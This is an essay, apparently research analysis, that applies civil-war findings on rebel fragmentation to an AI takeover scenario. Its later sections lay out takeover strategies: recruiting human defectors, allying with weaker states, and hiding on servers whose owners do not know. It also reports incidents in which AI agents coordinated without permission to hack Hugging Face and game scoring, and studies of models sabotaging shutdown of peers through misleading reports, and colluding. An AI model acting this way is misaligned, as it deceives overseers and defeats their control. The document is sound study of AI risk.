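Longoni describes rebels as more likely to win when they have allies, yet the table shows a slightly lower yearly chance of rebel victory in wars with alliances. Both can be true because wars with alliances last longer. If the yearly chances never changed, a war would last about ten years on average with alliances and about five without. Rebels would eventually win 7% of wars with alliances and 5% of those without, while the government would win 13% with and 21% without. Allies therefore seem to help rebels avoid defeat more than they help them win.

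This contradicts Krause's claim about alliances less than it seems to. His scale measures progress towards a state, so a movement crushed by the army and one that survives without gaining anything are both failures. An alliance could greatly improve a movement's chances of survival without changing its grade.

According to Longoni, Akcinaroglu also found that wars were less likely to end in a peace agreement when the rebels had allies. He had expected the opposite, since allied groups should be easier to negotiate with. Perhaps rebels with allies expect to win and so demand more than a group on its own would. The two studies are not independent, because they share data on alliances. These data also include allies from other conflicts, such as rebels in a neighbouring country. Most of the 1,064 entries have only one rebel group, yet 522 list allies, so many of these alliances were not between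 groups of the same movement.

### Why a split can lead to a deal

The number of groups had no significant effect on peace agreements in Longoni's data, and the estimate was slightly positive. A computer simulation in Michael Findley and Peter Rudloff's *Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars* (2012) suggests how this is possible. The simulated parties fight while they disagree about their chances of winning, learn from the fighting, and settle once they all prefer a deal to more war. They can also split during the war. Simulated wars with splits did not always last longer than those without, and they often ended in agreement.

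An example with invented numbers shows how a split can shorten a war. A government and a rebel group are fighting over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting on. The government thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, so it will accept no less than 65. The rebels think they have a 50% chance, so they insist on 40. Together they want 105, so they cannot agree. Then the rebel group splits, and half its members go home. Both sides can see the rebels are weaker, so the government raises its estimate to 80% and the rebels lower theirs to 35%. They now insist on 70 and 25, which adds up to 95, so a deal is possible.

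The split can also prolong the war. Suppose the half that left keeps fighting as a separate group, and each half believes it has a 30% chance of winning. Each would lose 10 by continuing, so each insists on at least 20. With the government's 70, the demands add up to 110, which is more than the 100 available to divide. A split's effect on the chance of a settlement depends on whether it brings the parties' expectations closer together.

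In the first case the rebels get a deal because they have become weaker. They can get at most 30, whereas before the split they would have refused anything below 40. Such an agreement ends the war but is hardly a success for the rebels, so counting agreements without looking at their terms would give a misleading answer about who gained.

### Four wars in Uganda

Longoni followed four conflicts in Uganda, mostly through published research and reports, to see how division among rebels affects a war from year to year. The first ended in 1986, when Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Army took power. Longoni thinks division hurt the rebels in this war, but notes that it also helped them, because groups of similar strength fought on different fronts and the government had to divide its army.

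Museveni's government then faced several rebel groups of its own. The Holy Spirit Movement broke away from the Uganda People's Democratic Army and took many of its fighters. The northern groups fought each other, and the government let them before it destroyed the two strongest. The groups all operated in the same region, so the army did not have to divide its forces this time. In 1992 only one weakened group was still active, and the conflict faded out.

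This second war is probably Longoni's best illustration of how infighting can ruin a rebellion, but it also shows a problem with his statistics. His model links each war's outcome to the number of rebel groups in the year the war ended. Only one group was left in 1992, so the model counts the rebels as unfragmented, even though he blames their collapse on earlier fragmentation. The problem is widespread, because every conflict in his data that had more than three groups ended only after the number had fallen. If a government destroys three groups and then defeats a fourth, the model counts this as a victory over a single group.

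In the third war, from 1994 to 2011, the main group was the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA). Sudan armed it so well that it was at first better equipped than the Ugandan army. Three more groups appeared from 1996 onwards: the West Nile Bank Front, a group that split from it, and the Allied Democratic Forces. Sudan had two of the three train with the LRA for three months. The LRA, the West Nile Bank Front and its splinter group had bases in southern Sudan, where the SPLA attacked them. The SPLA crushed the West Nile Bank Front within months. The Allied Democratic Forces were based across the Congolese border, and the Ugandan army had driven them out of Uganda by 2001. In 1999 Uganda and Sudan agreed to stop supporting each other's rebels, and the LRA lost much of its supply. The effect of the rebels' division is hard to judge because most of the groups also had to fight the SPLA and the strongest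 group lost its sponsor.

By 2013 only the Lord's Resistance Army and the Allied Democratic Forces survived. Both were small and scattered, and several states were pursuing them. Longoni thinks their division made little difference by then, because the Ugandan government was overwhelmingly stronger.

### Does division cause defeat?

Differences between the states that rebels face could explain much of what looks like an effect of rebel structure. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, William Quandt compares the enemies of the Algerians and the Palestinians. France could give up Algeria and remain a major power, and the European settlers had a country to go to. Israelis believed that a Palestinian victory would threaten their state's existence, and they had American support. Quandt doubts that the PLO could have won as the FLN did, even if it had eliminated all its smaller rivals.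 The Palestinians also lived under several governments, many of which sponsored their own Palestinian groups, which made it harder both to unite and to win.

Morocco is a counterexample to the idea that a movement needs a dominant group to win. Lawrence writes that France broke up the leadership of the main nationalist movement in 1952 and exiled the sultan in 1953. The movement fragmented, and an insurgency broke out in the cities and the countryside. France then brought the sultan back and granted independence, largely because it wanted to focus on keeping Algeria. One case cannot refute a theory about probabilities, and Krause says that dominance does not guarantee success. But Morocco was not among the four movements he studied, and a larger sample might contain more such cases.

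Krause replies that the strength and determination of the state cannot explain why the same movement does better at some times than at others. His comparisons within each movement hold the enemy and the goal more constant than a comparison between countries would, but not completely constant. France refused Algerian demands in 1945, but by 1962 it had given up most of its empire and had a president who accepted Algerian independence. Algerian aims had changed too. Lawrence argues that the nationalist leader Ferhat Abbas still wanted a republic federated with France in the 1940s, so his failure to obtain full independence is little evidence of the effects of division. Krause disagrees and quotes evidence that Abbas already expected independence to follow long negotiations.

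Fragmentation may also be a result of losing, which would make it look more harmful than it is. Lawrence notes that states divide their opponents through repression and by winning over some of their leaders. Other kinds of selection would make fragmentation look less harmful. A strong state may destroy small groups before their fighting has killed the 25 people required to enter the data, so the divided movements that do enter will often have faced weak states. New groups may also join a war because the government is already collapsing and they want a share of the victory. That could explain why rebel victory is, if anything, more common in Longoni's data when there are more groups.

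Dominance can also result from success. Krause's figures show Hamas reaching a third of Fatah's support in 1994, then falling back from 1995. In between, Fatah had begun to run the new Palestinian administration, with its jobs, police and foreign aid. The gains from the Oslo agreement may therefore have made Fatah dominant, rather than Fatah's dominance producing the gains. Schulhofer-Wohl adds that Israel signed the agreement partly because it feared that Hamas would soon leave it without a negotiating partner. If so, the rise of Hamas helped the movement obtain a concession that Krause attributes to the lack of a challenger to Fatah.

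The Algerian war followed a similar sequence. The FLN lost the Battle of Algiers in 1957, and the French killed or captured most of its leaders in the city. But Quandt argues that the fighting forced many undecided Algerians to choose a side, and most of them chose the FLN. A general strike that January closed the entire old city. The campaign failed militarily, but it helped give the FLN the dominance that later seemed to explain its victory.

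Existing research designs address parts of this problem. Krause ranks the groups at the start of each campaign, before its outcome, but a new campaign can begin when the ranking changes, so earlier gains and losses still affect the next starting ranking. Longoni's model gives each conflict its own baseline chance of each outcome, which helps account for lasting differences between wars, such as terrain, but not for a movement splitting because it has just started to lose. Tracing a single war can show the order of events, as in Uganda, but not how the same rebels would have fared if they had stayed together.

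A better test would need movements that divided for reasons unrelated to how the war was going, such as the accidental death of a leader. Even then, there may be too few wars to detect an effect. If researchers could choose at random which movements were divided, and division cut the chance of victory from 8% to 4%, they would need about 550 united and 550 divided movements for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Longoni's 29 years of data contain 285 conflicts.

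## Which effects would hold for a divided humanity facing a unified AI adversary

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think AI systems could one day take control of the world from humans. In several of their scenarios, misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, work together while humanity remains divided into rival states, companies and factions. The humans then somewhat resemble a fragmented rebel movement facing a single government.

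### Who makes the comparison

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares an AI takeover with three European conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he made his final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took over the whole region. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during a civil war, captured the emperor and then ruled through local puppets. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean with the help of allies he found in local conflicts.

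Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors won because they had somewhat better technology and more skill, or at least more experience, in strategy and diplomacy. An AI might therefore need only a moderate advantage. He also suggests that the war might be between groups of people rather than between humans and robots. People with AI advisers could defeat other people, and the advisers could end up as the real rulers. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle.

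Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that these cases prove nothing about AI. Readers objected that disease explains much of the Spanish success. He replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the capital, that it also killed Cortés's native allies, and that Afonso won without it. This answer is reasonable for Mexico and the Indian Ocean but works less well for Peru, where Pizarro arrived during an epidemic as well as a civil war.

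Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, relies on numbers instead of history. He assumes that AIs with roughly human abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. In his example, training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The AIs could then earn money and rent more computers.

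Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among the many companies and governments with AI won't help if the AIs on all sides are willing to coordinate against humans. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. He is responding to the common objection that these companies and governments will keep each other in check.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers the more hopeful claim that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of humans of similar size can use an equivalent strategy and gain about as much. Christiano says he meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument. One commenter, Wei Dai, objected that people may be unable to understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

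Division matters here because the claim is about what a *group* of humans can do. Suppose an AI controls 20% of the world's resources and humans control the other 80%. United humans would have four times the AI's resources. If they were split into four rival blocs with 20% each, a single bloc could match the AI only if it spent nothing on guarding against the others. If each bloc spent half its resources on that, it would have half as much left as the AI. The blocs' remaining resources would still total twice the AI's, but they could use that advantage only by combining their efforts.

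Kokotajlo and Karnofsky do not consider whether findings about divided rebels would apply to humanity. Any answer is an inference from the conditions that produce each effect in civil wars.

| Effect of division | Condition that produces it | Would it hold against an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Infighting | Rivals expect private gains worth fighting for | Yes, unless leaders believe that defeat would kill them too |
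| Changes of alliance | No party dominates | While the AI is still weak, but much less afterwards |
| Defection | A threatened group believes the enemy will protect it | Probably |
| Separate concessions | The enemy gains by conceding | While the AI needs time or resources |
| Long wars | The weak can survive out of reach | Doubtful for humans, more plausible for AIs |

### Infighting while the threat is unclear

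Rebel groups fight each other partly because the survivor can expect more power if the rebellion wins. States would have a similar motive if they thought whoever controlled the most capable AI would dominate everyone else. A state falling behind might also face what Pischedda calls a window of vulnerability, and attack before the gap grew.

A visible enemy sometimes restrains this kind of rivalry, as Russia did when it invaded Chechnya. But in one of Karnofsky's scenarios, the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. Meanwhile, governments could spend years treating each other as the main threat.

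The danger of extinction should make infighting less attractive to leaders, but only if they believe the danger is real. Suppose two equally strong states have a 90% chance of surviving an AI takeover attempt if they cooperate. One of them could crush the other first, but this would reduce its own chance of survival to 60%. Its leaders value survival at 80 points and sole control of the world at another 20, or 10 if they share control equally with the other state. Cooperating is then worth 81 points to them (90% of 90), and attacking is worth 60 (60% of 100). If they saw no danger of extinction, they would value cooperating at 90 points and attacking at 100, so they would prefer to attack.

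- Cooperating is worth 90% of 80 + 10, or 81 points.
- Attacking the rival is worth 60% of 80 + 20, or 60 points.

These leaders should cooperate. If they cared only about control and valued it at 100 points, they would attack, because attacking would still be worth 60 points and cooperating only 45. Leaders who think the AI is harmless would also attack, because they see no risk to their survival either way and value attacking at 100 points and cooperating at 90.

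The parties in the Warsaw Ghetto united only once death seemed certain, by which time they could no longer win. A threat from AI might be just as hard to recognise in time, especially if the AI were useful and most people had good experiences with it.

Many major powers have nuclear weapons, which gives them a strong reason not to attack each other, so their rivalry might do more harm in other ways. A government could hide evidence that its own AI was dangerous, or refuse to share a defence that would also protect its rivals. An AI that depended on machines instead of human labour would lose little from such quarrels, like the ruler in Kenkel's model whose income comes from oil.

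### Allying with the weaker side

Christia expects alliances to change often only where no party dominates. An AI far stronger than all states combined would leave them little reason to keep switching alliances, since no alliance between them could win. They might unite, or they might keep distrusting each other, as weak rebel groups often do.

But while an AI is still weak, a state that follows Christia's logic may choose it as a partner. Suppose one bloc of states has 45 of 100 points of power, another has 40, and an AI with its human supporters has 15. Any alliance with more than 50 points wins, and the winners divide the gains in proportion to their strength. The bloc with 40 points would get 47% of the gains by joining the larger bloc but 73% by joining the AI, so it should help the AI defeat the larger bloc.

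If the AI's side triples its strength to 45 during the war, its partner becomes the weaker member of the alliance. Christia would expect the partner to change sides before the victory, as Massoud's partners did in Kabul. But the partner would have to notice the AI's growth in time. Christia could follow the Afghan war from who held which province, whereas an AI could grow without taking territory, by running more copies on computers in places that already belonged to its supporters or to unsuspecting companies.

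Cortés's allies may have made a similar mistake. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk points out that the native peoples of Mexico were hostile to each other and looked for allies against the strongest local power. A few hundred foreigners probably seemed less dangerous than the Aztec empire. The native peoples could not learn from an earlier case how quickly the newcomers' position could change, and neither could the first states to ally with an AI.

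### Defecting to an AI

Rebels often join the government when other rebels are about to destroy them and the government offers weapons and protection. A state losing a war against another state could be just as desperate. An AI might offer to disable the enemy's computers or run the losing state's air defences, and that state might accept even on poor terms.

Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit people through deception, threats, and genuine promises of better treatment after a takeover. Christiano worries about people who give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. For example, an investor might give an AI control of a company, without meaning to betray anyone, because the AI makes more money than human managers do.

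An AI's promise to defectors only has to be believable when they accept it. Governments usually have a further use for rebels who change sides, because they know the area and can help police it. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, the same commenter says that the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, were treated better than other native peoples after the conquest. Human allies could be similarly useful to an AI by signing contracts, renting buildings and repairing machines. But the AI might need them less as robots improved, and they could then lose their protection.

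Colonel Karuna knew that he was joining the Sri Lankan army, but a president who relied on a misaligned AI adviser might defect unknowingly, still believing that every decision served the country. Other states would also find such a defection hard to detect, since the president would sincerely deny it.

Ordinary followers might have less power to limit the damage. Desertions weakened Machar and Karuna, but a leader who depended mainly on AI-controlled drones would not face that problem.

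### Separate deals

While an AI still needed time, computers or a safe place to operate, it could gain from a partial peace, as Myanmar's army did. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might make a deal in which a government helps them defend some territory. In return, they could offer medical discoveries, money or protection from a neighbour.

Other governments would then face the bystander's problem in the model by Che and colleagues, because they could not be sure that the AI would stop there. The AI and the government that signed the deal would both have strong reasons to describe it as a special case.

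Such concessions would probably stop once the AI no longer needed anything from humans. The divided movements that Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham studied faced governments that usually wanted to keep ruling the population, so those governments gained something by satisfying part of it. An AI that could do without human workers, soldiers and taxpayers would have much less reason to make even a small concession.

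Humans might also be the ones offering concessions, since they would start in power. Suppose an AI would accept a fixed share of the world's computing power in return for peace. Most states might agree, but one might keep trying to shut the AI down. The AI then could not rely on the others' promises and might decide that fighting was safer. In David Cunningham's terms, every state able to continue the conflict alone would be a veto player. Karnofsky would welcome a compromise that respected whatever rights AIs might have, but does not expect one from AIs that could defeat humanity outright.

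### Who could survive a long war

Divided rebels can keep a war going for decades if the army cannot reach them, but humans fighting a very capable AI might have no such refuge. Every country would be part of the same war, so nobody could retreat to a neutral neighbour. An AI also might not have to control the countryside to attack people there. Karnofsky thinks AIs might develop biological weapons, and an epidemic can reach villages that an army cannot. Some people could still survive for a long time in remote places, particularly if the AI did not care enough to look for them, but they would have little chance of recovering what they had lost.

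The AIs might be better at hiding than humans. Karnofsky imagines a large population of them in a small space, possibly underground, or spread over many sites. Some could run on servers whose owners don't know what the machines are doing. If people found and closed one site, the others could continue. A long war is therefore easier to imagine if humans have the upper hand and the AIs are the insurgents.

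### Why humanity is not a rebel movement

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a population waiting for a good moment to revolt, which makes humanity the government. This comparison is more natural for the beginning of such a conflict, because people control the land, power stations and chip factories, and could cut off power to many AIs. In Longoni's data on civil conflicts, governments won more than twice as often as rebels.

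Being the incumbent does not unite humanity, however. The closest parallel among the cases may be Azerbaijan in 1993, when Huseynov marched on Baku while the country was losing a war. Humanity could also quickly lose the advantage of being the incumbent if the number of AIs grew as fast as Karnofsky thinks possible.

States are better organised than most rebel groups, with tax systems, chains of command and officials who can sign an agreement for the whole country. Fewer would split after a single defeat, so Christia's explanation of such splits seems less relevant. The ties between states are much weaker than those within them. In Bakke and colleagues' terms, the United Nations has great breadth, because nearly every state belongs to it, but little depth, because it cannot force a major power to obey. No world institution has the authority over national armies that the State Defense Committee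 had over the militias in Nagorno-Karabakh.

One dominant state could perhaps organise a common defence. Krause's results give this some support, though they come from only four national movements. The same state would probably be developing some of the most powerful AI, so its rivals might suspect, perhaps rightly, that "common defence" was an excuse for keeping them behind.

Another large difference is that humanity could go extinct. Southern Sudan still became independent twenty years after the SPLA split, but humanity could not recover from a mistake that killed everyone. Rebels who merely survive have usually failed to get what they wanted, but for people threatened with extinction, survival is most of the goal. Longoni's finding that allies protect rebels against defeat is therefore more relevant than the small number of rebel victories in his data. However, the wars he studied were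 very different, so the size of the effect in them is not evidence of its size in an AI conflict.

The United States could put pressure on the warring parties in Bosnia, and China on those in Myanmar, but no outside power could make human states keep an agreement on common defence. States would have to punish each other for breaking it, and the strongest states would be the hardest to punish.

However, an AI could act like an outside sponsor that prefers a divided movement. It could supply two rival states with technology to keep both dependent on the AI and suspicious of each other.

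### Evidence that AI systems could act together

Karnofsky's argument assumes a unified adversary. He does not explain in detail how AIs would coordinate, but notes that they would have many ways to communicate, such as email. Since he wrote, researchers have watched large numbers of AI agents (AI systems that work on a task by taking their own actions on a computer) cooperate without permission.

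In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and a few gave assignments to many of the others. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

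This shows that AI agents can organise themselves quickly, but these agents had unusually little to fight over. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and all would have gained from a way to trick the scoring system. One agent's success did not reduce another's score. Recruitment for the risky experiments usually targeted agents with little of their budget left, which had little to lose. About 95% of the agents were also copies of a single model.

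Even these agents quarreled. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent's complaint that others were blocking its work and ignoring its requests to pause. Copies of the same model also could not assume that the others were honest. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents eventually developed a way to sign messages because some had impersonated others.

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether models would protect another AI from shutdown. All eight models did so in some experiments without being told to, for example by giving misleading reports or disabling the shutdown mechanism. They protected an AI more often if it had cooperated with them before, but sometimes protected uncooperative ones too. The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something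 resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The general aversion looks like the better explanation, because in a later experiment models protected a human employee from dismissal about as readily as they protected an AI from shutdown. If models have no special loyalty to other AIs, the fact that they protect them gives less reason to expect AIs to unite against humans. Protecting other AIs could still make models harder to control, since people need to be able to shut down a dangerous system without another one interfering.

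### Evidence that they would be divided

Models behave differently when their interests conflict. Researchers often test this with social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all would do better if everyone cooperated. In *CoopEval* (2026), all the modern models acted selfishly throughout the basic versions of these games. Extra rules could make cooperation worthwhile, but some worked much better than others when different models played together. The models mostly justified their choices by their own gains, much as the leaders do in Christia's theory.

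*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were similarly good at coordination and strategic reasoning but differed in how much they cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's models cooperated 69–72% of the time and Google's 8% to 57%. Some models cooperated until the last of ten rounds, then betrayed their partner when the partner could no longer respond. The repeated rounds may explain why these models cooperated at all, since a player has more reason to cooperate if it expects to meet its partner again.

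The developer's identity was a good predictor of cooperation in this study. AIs from different companies might therefore resemble groups in a fragmented movement more than members of one organisation. Copies of a single model would be the most likely to act as a unified group.

Cooperation can also depend on how much of the past a model has in memory. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the small OpenAI model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with one earlier round in memory, but 25% of the time with 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated in nearly every round regardless of memory length. An alliance of AIs that worked well in its first weeks might therefore break down later, depending on which models were in it.

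Some models withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analysed 8,807 passages of agents' private reasoning and concluded that the less successful models did this deliberately. They treated information as something to trade, although all of them would have done better by sharing it. *Colosseum* (2026) found that most models showed a tendency to collude when given secret channels, but that agents sometimes failed to carry out the plans they had made together.

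These games differ greatly from a struggle for control of the world, and a model that betrays its partner for a few points might cooperate with the same partner if both faced shutdown. But the combined evidence resembles the pattern in civil wars. AI agents cooperate well when they want the same result, and much less reliably when each can gain at the others' expense.

Developers can also influence how united their systems are. OpenAI believes that its agents' unauthorised communication grew out of training models to work together. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that new training will teach models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. This may help, but companies are unlikely to stop teaching cooperation altogether because they also want agents that work well in teams.

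### A divided adversary could still win

The conquistadors fought each other as well as the local rulers. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war during the conquest of Peru. Kokotajlo was astonished that the local rulers failed to play the Europeans off against each other. He supposes that the conquerors were "united in the ways that mattered", and expects that AIs could also compete fiercely and still take over.

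Unity explains little unless we can say beforehand which kinds matter. Research on rebels suggests that it matters whether the losers of an internal fight can join the enemy. After Cortés defeated the force sent to arrest him, its survivors joined his army instead of helping the Aztecs, which left him with more soldiers than before. The Tamil Tigers' attacks on their rivals had the opposite effect, because many survivors went over to the government.

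A divided group of AIs would therefore be less dangerous if an AI losing to another had a reason to turn to humans. People might offer to preserve it, or give it some of what it wanted, in return for information about the others. The AI would have to believe that they would keep their promise after the danger had passed, which is the same commitment problem that defecting rebels face. Human division would make the promise harder to believe, because one government could offer protection and another could still destroy the AI.

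Little evidence so far suggests that AIs would inform on each other without such an offer. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the July attack, quotes three agents that considered whether to warn humans, but investigators found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried to.
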